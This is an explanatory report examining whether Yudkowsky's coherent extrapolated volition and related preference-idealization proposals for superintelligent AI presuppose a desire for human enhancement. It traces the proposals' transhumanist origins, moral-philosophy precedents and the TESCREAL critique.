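# Do proposals to extrapolate human preferences assume that people want enhancement?

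## What extrapolation proposals are and what they are accused of

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if their knowledge, thinking and character were improved in specified ways. The idea belongs to a debate about what goal people should give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, if they could build one and get it to pursue whatever goal they chose. The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, the machine would act on humankind's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree.

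Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an idealization, a rule that replaces a person's actual preferences with those of an improved version of that person. Any such rule raises the question of who decided what counts as an improvement. This report examines the suspicion that the improved person, as described in these proposals, is already close to wanting to exceed human limits.

### Fred and the two boxes

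Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for A because he guesses it is there, but it is in B. His decision is for box A, yet in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. He describes it in several ways. Fred would be happier on opening B, he would look back and wish he had chosen B, he was after the box with the diamond all along, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions all agree in Fred's case, so it doesn't matter which one defines volition, but they may not agree in other cases. For example, a person whose character has changed may be content with an outcome that no fact, supplied beforehand, would have led them to choose.

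Yudkowsky then asks what Fred's volition would be on a harder question, how to write the code of a safe AI. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI. To answer, he would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Today's Fred probably would not recognize the man he would become. Even so, some of his present wishes apply directly. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

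"Volition" covers both handing Fred box B, which is ordinary helpfulness, and consulting a Fred with decades of extra learning and a better brain, which is not. Most of the dispute about enhancement is about what lies between these two cases.

### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that computes a volition. He states the dynamic he favours in one sentence, which he describes as poetic, and then explains it clause by clause.

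The extrapolated wish is, first, what we would want if we "knew more", as in the case of the boxes. It is also what we would want if we "thought faster", which covers poor solutions to problems. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky stipulates that "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, an extension that will need separate treatment.

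The clause "were more the people we wished we were" extends the procedure from beliefs and reasoning to character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he must stop Steve from hurting others. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The standard of improvement comes from Fred, so the procedure may make him kinder or cleverer only if he wishes for the change, even if those are good traits to have.

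The next clause, "had grown up farther together", requires the procedure to model people in one another's company, since a person who made every decision alone would be a poor guide to what anyone wants. Yudkowsky also hopes the procedure will capture the social forces that make people nicer, but he allows that it might exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating.

Two further clauses restrict what the machine may do with the results. It acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it should leave the options open. And it acts where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. It isn't a majority vote, since a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused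 preference held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky later had to correct a common misreading of the word, in a note that the forum LessWrong quotes. "Coherent" carries no promise that human wishes will turn out to agree; it tells the machine to act only on the parts that do. (People also use "CEV" loosely for the idealized wishes of a single person, which drops this restriction altogether.)

The sentence ends with two clauses that apply the procedure to itself: "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first limits the procedure to the desires a person would want it to count. The second allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

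### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, the answer would look obvious to you, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

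Distance matters most here because it gives the present person's wishes some weight against those of the improved one. Yudkowsky proposes that distance and spread should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. In his example, if our remote future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we cannot grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By this rule, if only a very remote version of a person would want enhancement, that wish should carry little weight as an instruction to enhance.

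Yudkowsky hopes for this limit on distant wishes, but CEV does not guarantee it. Later in the same document, he reclassifies his rules about coherence and influence as features of a pleasant world to live in, which might or might not appear in the first version of the procedure.

### A first procedure, and Bostrom's use of it

This change of mind follows from the role Yudkowsky gives CEV as an *initial dynamic*, the first extrapolation procedure, which may later replace itself. The programmers only need a starting procedure good enough to work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. He chose a collective procedure as the starting point because humanity could later replace it with one that grants each individual their own extrapolated wish, but could not move back. Separate individual wishes would have no means of rewriting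 the rules between them. The programmers may switch the process off, and may appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer yes or no, but they may not steer it.

Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which describes the directions of extrapolation more soberly, as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and more reflectivity, meaning knowledge of oneself and some control over oneself. It also advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because the target is too complicated to hit on a first attempt.

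The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the proposal to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 13 he treats CEV as a leading example of indirect normativity, his term for giving a machine a method of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. His main reason for this approach is our own ignorance. Earlier generations held moral views we now find appalling, and if we built our present views into a superintelligence, we would lock in our mistakes too. Bostrom takes CEV seriously but does not settle on it, and he also discusses rivals, such as instructing the machine to do whatever is morally right.

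### Enhancement, and a woman who declines it

Enhancement means raising a person's abilities or lifespan beyond what health requires. It includes giving a healthy adult the memory of a prodigy, but not treating a failing memory, which is medicine. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists more exotic cases, such as indefinitely long life or a new sense like echolocation.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to use technology to exceed present human limits, and that doing so is desirable. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes its ultimate goal as becoming posthuman, which means having abilities that greatly exceed those any present human can have. The claim that enhancement is desirable is easy to overlook. The transhumanist Max More has described the movement partly as a study of the promises and dangers of such technologies, and *The Politics and Ethics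 of Transhumanism* objects that this underplays transhumanists' faith that enhancement will do more good than harm. The objection seems right, and it leaves room for a person who would permit enhancement without recommending it.

A bioconservative holds that people should resist some or all enhancement because it threatens something valuable in human life. Some would resist it through law and public policy. Porter notes a particular worry about a break in continuity between humans and whatever comes after them.

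Ruth, an invented example used from here on, lives among her relatives in a close community. She is offered a treatment that would raise her memory and reasoning far above the normal range. She declines it, partly because she greatly overestimates its medical danger. She also values sharing the limits of the people around her, forgetting what they forget and needing their help as they need hers. Ruth is a refuser, a person who declines enhancement for themselves. She need not be a bioconservative, since she may not object to strangers enhancing themselves.

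"Knew more" treats her first reason the way it treats Fred's guess about box A. She would drop it once she learned the true risk, and the distance is short because she would agree as soon as someone showed her the figures. Her second reason is not a factual guess like Fred's, though it might rest partly on a mistake, for instance if her family secretly wanted the treatment. If she is right about her family, more facts would not change this reason, and whether it survives depends on the other clauses.

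### Three charges

The complaint that extrapolation proposals assume people want enhancement conflates three claims.

1. The origin charge: the proposals come from transhumanism.
2. The procedure charge: their idealizing steps favour enhancement, whatever the authors intended.
3. The outcome charge: the authors assume that idealized people want enhancement.

Each of these charges can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a committed transhumanist writes a rule that only corrects factual errors, and doesn't guess what people will then want. The origin charge is true of this rule. But Ruth keeps her attachment to shared limits and may well go on refusing the treatment, while someone who *under*estimated its danger would now turn against it. The rule has no tilt toward enhancement, and its author has assumed nothing about the result.

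A group of clergy with no link to transhumanism, who expect people to refuse enhancement, might write a rule that consults a far more intelligent version of each person. If the simulated Ruth stops caring about limits only because she no longer has them, the procedure charge holds and the others fail. An economist who has never met a transhumanist might adopt the rule that corrects only factual errors, and take for granted that informed people will want enhancement much as they want spectacles. Then only the outcome charge holds. The economist's expectation doesn't affect the rule, and Ruth may still refuse enhancement once her factual errors are corrected.

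The charges also require different evidence: biography and publication history for the first, an analysis of the clauses for the second, and the authors' predictions for the third.

The origin charge has the most prominent backers. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper in which the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies with transhumanism at its head. Jacobin (2025) reports that Torres also claims many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a future in which digital beings replace biological humans. These claims concern an industry's goal and its leaders' beliefs, and one could accept both without having a view on whether a machine should follow the wishes of a better-informed Ruth. To use them against CEV, a critic would have to add that Yudkowsky and Bostrom moved in transhumanist circles and explain why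 that counts against the proposal.

Two essays in *The New Atlantis*, a journal critical of transhumanism, come closer to Yudkowsky's work. Rubin (2011), in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, argues that people would relate to a morally superior machine as children do to an adult. If its judgment seemed wrong to them, they could not tell whether it had failed or understood more than they did. This is a difficulty for any long-distance extrapolation. The companion essay, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, ties the project to the transhumanists' disdain for human shortcomings and asks why people who hope to perfect the body would not try to perfect the soul too. It makes the origin charge and hints at the outcome charge.

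Both essays, however, take their definition of a friendly AI from Yudkowsky's 2001 *Creating Friendly AI*. That definition explicitly protects Ruth by ruling out involuntary "alteration", whereas CEV contains no explicit protection for her. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had once ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual interference but was no longer sure. He guessed that CEV's successor would contain a bill of rights, but he declined to write one into the initial dynamic because programmers who did so would be deciding for everyone. A critic who cares about refusers therefore has more to object to in CEV than in the definition that *The New Atlantis* attacked. Applying the essays' criticisms to CEV is a reconstruction, and it has to rest on the clauses of the 2004 text.

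Some critics do name extrapolated volition, and their objections are closer to the procedure charge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to succeed in the hunt and become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a question about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical toy. The contrast makes it plausible that education changes what people care about as well as how they pursue it. Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* reports a related warning, that using rationality to define ends might overwrite the volition the AI should serve. Neither point mentions enhancement. The procedure charge also requires that people like Ruth lose their reasons for refusing more often than others lose their reasons for accepting.

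The outcome charge is the hardest to attribute to any critic, and as a charge against CEV it too is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky answers a related accusation in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he insists that the builders of a friendly AI do not directly impress their personal values on it. He thereby denies that he would write a taste for enhancement into the machine, but he could still expect idealized people to share that taste.

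## The transhumanist setting in which extrapolated volition was written

Dated documents, most of them by Yudkowsky, support much of the charge that CEV has transhumanist origins. They show that he was part of an organized transhumanist community from the age of seventeen and brought his early work on AI goals to that community first. The community's influence on CEV itself is harder to establish.

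### The Extropian mailing list

The Extropians were an online group of libertarian transhumanists, most active in the 1990s. A retrospective post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the prominent members, along with the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Messages from the time are better evidence. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. He described the Extropians as "transhuman technology advocates" and "our happy group", and said he subscribed to their mailing list. He may have read the list earlier, but this can't be checked because nobody had archived its first years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, reacted with horror when he learned of the gap.

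The 1996 letter also contains wording close to CEV's. The interviewee had told *Fortune* that people should be able to design exactly the bodies they want, and Yudkowsky replied that they could redesign their minds too. He saw no reason why short-term memory should hold only seven items, or why people shouldn't think millions of times faster, since "you could speed up your neurons, put in some new ones". In 2004, he used "thought faster" to include running existing mental processes on more computing power and "more neurons". The letter describes upgrading real people, whereas CEV involves upgrading only a simulated person. The similarity doesn't prove that one passage came from the other, but in both he treats intelligence as something that can be increased by adding parts.

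Yudkowsky did not describe himself as a typical Extropian. In February 1998, he described the Extropians as a distinct culture with its own art and terminology, and valued it as a help toward the Singularity, the expected moment when smarter-than-human minds transform the world (Yudkowsky, 1998, *Re: Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept*). That December, a newcomer asked how Extropianism differed from transhumanism. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that Extropians centred their philosophy on technological advance, while transhumanists wanted to change themselves and surpass their own limits, and that most people in either group belonged to both. He called himself "a fanatic Singularitarian". He wanted something smarter and more ethical than himself to exist, and he did not care what happened to him or the human race afterwards.

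Some transhumanists still insist on this distinction. Vita-More (2026), in *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, argues that belief in a coming singularity neither defines transhumanism nor is required to take part in it. She writes as an advocate, but the difference is real. Yudkowsky's stated goal in the December message is to create a greater mind, which doesn't require anyone to enhance themselves.

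The list also debated whether people could understand posthumans, a problem that later arose for CEV. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed it with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in September 1998. Hal Finney opened with the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which suggests that trying to understand posthumans is hopeless. Yudkowsky wrote two of the fifteen posts that survive in a published selection, and his later notion of distance addresses the same worry. The 2004 paper warns that extrapolation might end in "a Power", Vinge's word for a superhuman intelligence in his novels.

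### From the list to the Singularity Institute

In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible (*LIST: Singularitarians*, 1999). He called the Extropian list its "original parent". The new list's charter excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, and referred anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians.

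The first email on a third list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), dates from February 2000, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. An early participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking future technologies. The two groups stayed on good terms. When SL4 held its first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) told members in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organization, was lending them its server.

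The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which published CEV, began in the same year as SL4. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians about a strategy with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* called for a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it reached transhuman ability. Its builders would have to finish before nanotechnology was developed, because Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He founded the Institute that July. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the original purpose as accelerating AI and dates the focus on risk to 2005. But 2005 is too late, because in 2001 the Institute published a nearly book-length work on making AI safe.

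That work is the strongest link between CEV and the transhumanist community. In April 2001, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a draft that he said he was circulating "in the community first", and asked for comments (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001). The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), includes an endorsement from Drexler and gives the goal of AI research as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". Its quick summary of what a friendly AI would do includes "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Few people outside futurist circles would have listed stupidity, though the word "involuntary" again protects Ruth.

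*Creating Friendly AI* also anticipates CEV's central idea. Yudkowsky imagines a "truly perfect" friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misjudged what that was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to follow it. But according to the Alignment Forum's summary, *creating friendly ai*, the work is about the design of goal systems and leaves the content of the goals aside; CEV supplied that content three years later.

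Yudkowsky was nineteen in 1998, when he told the Extropians that he did not care what became of the human race, and anyone who quotes that message against CEV is quoting a view he had given up by 2004. In the 2004 paper, he recalls a huge philosophical blunder he made at sixteen, when he thought that a friendly AI required only a powerful self-improving process that could then be left to run on its own. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. The first motive he gives for CEV is to defend humans, the future of humankind and "humane nature", by which he means what human beings wish they were.

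### Bostrom's part

Bostrom had a more official role in transhumanism than Yudkowsky, but he did not write CEV. In 1998, he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, as Bostrom records in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, Rubin (2008) names the Association and the Extropy Institute as the foremost of the movement's many organizations. He bases his account of the movement's aims largely on the Association's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he credits to Bostrom. The 2003 edition calls for developing and making widely available technologies that would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

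This is strong evidence that Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to publicize CEV, had led a transhumanist organization, but weak evidence about the clauses, because Yudkowsky wrote them ten years before Bostrom discussed them in *Superintelligence*.

### The paper's own account of its sources

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky gives a novel as the only origin of his idea and names no moral philosopher as a source. He says he started thinking about volitional models of friendliness when he read Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), and adds, "blame the next billion years on him". Most of the novel's main characters are conscious software. The novel also portrays biological humans who distrust an offer to join them, even as a catastrophe approaches Earth.

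Yudkowsky doesn't explain what in the novel gave him the idea. The remark is partly a joke, and comes in a passage about how small accidents, such as a bird chirping at the programmers' window, might change history. But it dates the start of the idea to 1997 or later, when he was already among the Extropians. In the same passage, he concedes that the programmers' choice of how to ground the AI in humanity will matter a great deal, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

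Yudkowsky was plainly writing for people who already shared his vocabulary and took superintelligence seriously. The paper ends with ten questions, four of them labeled "Frequently Asked". Christian Rovner, whose name links to the SL4 wiki, and Samantha Atkins asked two each, and Philip Sutton and someone who signs as XR7 asked one each. The paper also sets a rule that members of the SL4 mailing list had to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about what CEV would output. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity. Anyone could still point out a problem without donating.

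Their questions are what one would expect from such people. Atkins asks why humanity should not "recursively self-improve" instead of having an AI solve its problems. Rovner worries that CEV could coerce individuals, which is the closest any of them comes to a concern for people like Ruth. None of the ten questions is about whether a cleverer version of a person might favour enhancement only because it was cleverer. Yudkowsky selected the questions, so somebody may have raised the point elsewhere. Still, a clause about extra neurons was unlikely to surprise readers who wondered why humanity did not upgrade itself.

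### Idealized preference in moral philosophy

The idea that a person's good is what a better-placed version of them would want is much older than the Extropians. Vita-More dates transhumanism's rise to prominence to the 1990s, and by then moral philosophers had been working with idealized judgment for about a century. Four of their theories closely resemble CEV.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, considers a definition of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907). On this definition, a person's future good on the whole is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realized them in imagination.

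In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth explains moral judgments through the reactions of an imaginary observer who knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly at once. The observer is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant available information to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and sees which desires fade. Brandt allows no rewards, punishments or moral pressure, because he wants only the information to change the person's desires.

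John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The judgments should be ones the person makes confidently, when not upset or frightened and with nothing to gain.

These theories are precedents for CEV, but nothing in the 2004 paper shows that Yudkowsky drew on them. He was using Rawls's term by 2008, when he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a friendly AI would superpose "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". He may have known the philosophers' work earlier or come up with the idea independently. Either way, the precedents suggest that a person need not be a transhumanist to think of consulting people's idealized wishes.

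### What CEV adds

"Knew more" has a counterpart in Sidgwick, Firth and Brandt, and the extra week of thought about how to reach the banana is the sort of reflection Rawls asks of anyone. "Were more the people we wished we were" departs further from the older theories. Brandt lets information weaken Fred's hatred of Steve, if it can, and Firth defines his observer as having no such passions. CEV reduces the hatred directly, because Fred himself wishes to be rid of it. The clauses about growing up together and about coherence are also new, since all four philosophers describe a single idealized judge, and none of them was writing instructions for a machine that would act on the judge's verdict. But an author with no interest in enhancement could have made any of these additions.

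Greater mental capacity, which Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" counts as part of thinking faster, looks more like a transhumanist contribution. Brandt requires nothing similar, so cognitive psychotherapy would rid Ruth of her exaggerated fear of the treatment but wouldn't make her more intelligent. Rawls had argued in an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), that a competent moral judge needs only normal intelligence, because ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones.

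Sidgwick's and Firth's theories make the contrast less sharp. Both require superhuman powers without calling them an enhancement, since no human being could foresee every consequence of every possible act, let alone picture them all vividly. This matters particularly in Ruth's case, because she might need some of the abilities the treatment would give her to adequately imagine life after it. Moral philosophers were therefore using the idea of greater capacity well before 2004, and Peter Railton explicitly gave it to his idealized adviser in the 1980s.

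Sidgwick and Firth require only as much mental capacity as the judge needs to take in the facts, whereas in CEV Yudkowsky treats added capacity as a modification in its own right. When Rovner asks how extrapolation works, Yudkowsky answers that the machine would approximate the result of performing "upgrades on your mind", such as inserting new knowledge, having you think for a year, and seeing what you believed after growing up for fifty more years. More neurons could be another such upgrade, even if they didn't help you grasp any particular fact. The clause sets no upper limit on added neurons, and its only caveat is that they may add distance.

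The extension from thinking faster to thinking smarter is also the part of the procedure that most resembles what Yudkowsky was saying about brains in 1996. It is the best textual evidence for the charge that the proposal inherited its assumptions from transhumanism. The other clauses contain much less evidence for it.

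## The TESCREAL critique and whether a proposal's origins count against it

Yudkowsky wrote about adding neurons to brains in 1996 and again in CEV. This counts against CEV only if a proposal's origins can count against it. The best-known case that such origins matter is Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements that they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, and longtermists think that effects on the far future are among the most important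 considerations in ethics.

### The four premises

Gebru and Torres want to explain why so many people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could match people at almost any mental task. According to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they used the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude, in the words of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

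One premise is that the movements share people and institutions. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, lists Bostrom under four of the seven movements and Yudkowsky under three. It also traces their funding. For example, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was an early backer of the AI company DeepMind. This premise is well supported, but it adds little to the case against CEV, because Yudkowsky's messages already place him among the Extropians.

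Another premise is that the movements descend from eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists hoped to get people with desirable traits to have more children ("positive" eugenics) and to stop those they judged unfit from having any ("negative" eugenics). California sterilized people by force from 1909 to 1979. The link to transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call what followed in the 1990s a second wave of eugenics. By then, new genetic technologies were expected to change people within one generation, and individuals were supposed to choose the changes for themselves.

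Huxley's link to eugenics is better supported than the Extropians' link to Huxley. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 but the movement to the late 1980s, and a shared word doesn't prove that the later group took its values from the earlier one. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, traces the bundle to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics. CEV may also descend from the work of moral philosophers who, since Sidgwick, had been defining a person's good by idealized preference. A critic who singles out one of these origins needs to explain why it matters most.

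Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements share values. They find in all of them a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse, with AGI as the possible cause of either. They also find the old eugenicists' prejudices and preoccupation with IQ. Globaia lists some of the evidence for this:

- In messages to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence.
- In a 2002 paper, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, in a list of threats to humanity's future.
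- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for rating people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, an IQ of 100 cost a candidate points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them.

These examples are good evidence about the people and organizations involved, but weaker evidence about all seven movements. Bostrom, for instance, added that evolution works so slowly that other developments would overtake the threat he had listed. Still, the examples make it reasonable to ask whether people in this community valued intelligence so highly that they stopped noticing they were making a value judgment.

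The last premise is that the bundle drives the pursuit of AGI. The evidence concerns who named the goal and who funded it. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, was a cosmist who wanted to build "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to him, later co-founded DeepMind. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views and may not know about them, but they claim that the ideologies drive the race anyway.

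### How far this reaches CEV

Jaiswal's summary covers the paper from its method to its recommendations and doesn't mention extrapolated volition. The argument's four premises are about the wish to build a very powerful machine, whereas CEV is a proposal about what such a machine should do, so a critic has to adapt the argument to use it against CEV.

One of Gebru and Torres's arguments applies to CEV with little adaptation and doesn't depend on where the proposal came from. Their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. Engineers can test a system with a specific application against its task, but they can't test an undefined system for safety. A machine running CEV would be an extreme case, since its task is to do whatever humankind would want under conditions that nobody can reproduce. This is a serious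 problem for CEV, but it would be just as serious if idealized people all shared Ruth's view of enhancement.

The comparison with eugenics bears more directly on Ruth. Defenders of enhancement usually reply that the state once imposed eugenics on people, while individuals would choose enhancement for themselves. This reply doesn't work for CEV without some extra protection for people who refuse, because CEV would act on the choice of a simulated and improved Ruth, even though the real Ruth has already refused.

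*Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats Gebru and Torres's account of AI safety's eugenic roots and combines it with the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. It argues that the TESCREAL bundle promises to liberate all of humanity but has a conception of "Man" that leaves out Black and marginalized people. A critic of CEV could similarly ask whose idea of a better mind the programmers would use when they simulate an improved person. That question is about the procedure, and its answer doesn't depend on the proposal's origins.

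### Torres on "humanity" and "extinction"

Torres has since aimed the critique more directly at Yudkowsky. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Torres's response in Truthdig, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, argues that this warning misleads readers because Yudkowsky and Soares use "humanity" and "extinction" in unusual senses.

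The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of extinction. *Terminal extinction* happens when our species, *Homo sapiens*, dies out. *Final extinction* happens when it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would cause both. If people created posthuman successors before dying out, only terminal extinction would have happened.

Torres says that for Yudkowsky and Soares "humanity" includes posthuman successors, so humanity ends only if our species dies out and leaves none. Torres adds that the future they hope for, with a superintelligence under control, would push our species aside and eventually eliminate it. On this view, *Homo sapiens* dies out whether or not anyone learns to control AI.

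Torres's evidence for the definition is indirect. The Truthdig article quotes no passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares define humanity this way. It relies mainly on interviews in which Yudkowsky says, among other things, that he would not mind being replaced by something better. The book warns that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak", which fits Torres's reading because it leaves room for a replacement that isn't bleak, but also fits the view that humanity should not be replaced at all.

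Other writers do define the word broadly. Torres (2025) quotes two such definitions in the bioethics paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth would itself count as humanity, so humanity would have survived. By Greaves and MacAskill's, this would be true only if the machine was our descendant and had at least comparable moral status. Torres points out that two people can therefore agree that human extinction would be terrible and still want incompatible things.

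The argument is weakest where Torres infers a plan from a definition. A person who counts posthumans as human may still want *Homo sapiens* to continue beside them. Torres does have evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence eventually, since their institute wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". But their definition of humanity doesn't establish the further prediction that our species would then disappear.

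### Two readings of "humankind" in CEV

Torres's distinction exposes an ambiguity in CEV. Yudkowsky wants to defend "humankind" and describes the procedure in terms of what "we" would want. Those words could cover only members of our species or also include whatever our species becomes. The choice affects CEV in two places.

First, it affects whose wishes count. At the start, the two readings give the same answer, because no posthumans exist yet. In Arbital's version, the machine extrapolates the wishes of currently existing humans, including Ruth. The readings give different answers if the initial dynamic replaces itself with a procedure that runs again later. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 firmly oppose a future without *Homo sapiens*. Under CEV's coherence rule, their opposition might be enough to stop the machine from acting. Now suppose that the other 90 become posthumans and each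 produces 100 successors, all of whom count as humankind. The same 10 people, still opposed, are now about one in 900, and their opposition may no longer be enough to stop the machine.

How "humankind" is read also affects what would count as success. Suppose the Last Judge sees a flourishing posthuman world in which communities like Ruth's died out a century ago. A judge who took "humankind" to mean our species would see a catastrophe, while one who used Greaves and MacAskill's definition might approve. Both could sincerely say that they were defending humankind.

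But even the narrow reading doesn't guarantee that our species will survive. Under CEV, *Homo sapiens* has only the value that people's extrapolated wishes give it. If nearly everyone now alive would, on reflection, want posthuman successors and no more human children, CEV could bring about terminal extinction even if only humans' wishes were counted.

It isn't obvious that Torres should object to that outcome. In the bioethics paper, Torres defends, with some qualifications, what they call an equivalence view, according to which human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in getting there. On this view, nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children. Yet in Truthdig, Torres urges readers to value our species "as an end in itself", which suggests that its disappearance would be a loss even if it were voluntary and painless.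 The paper leaves some room for this, since Torres also expresses sympathy for a view that counts such further losses.

If Torres relies on the equivalence view, the objection to CEV has to be about consent. The real Ruth and her neighbours never agreed to let their way of life end. At most, their simulated counterparts did, and CEV's supporters and people who would refuse enhancement disagree mainly about whether that makes the outcome voluntary. If Torres relies on the value of the species, the objection is closer to those of Leon Kass and other bioconservatives.

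### Replies to the critique

Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk is the fullest reply considered here to the TESCREAL argument, and Brennan concedes a good deal. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will strongly influence how it goes, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice, such as that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan finds the TESCREAL label useful when it draws attention to assumptions that insiders no longer notice.

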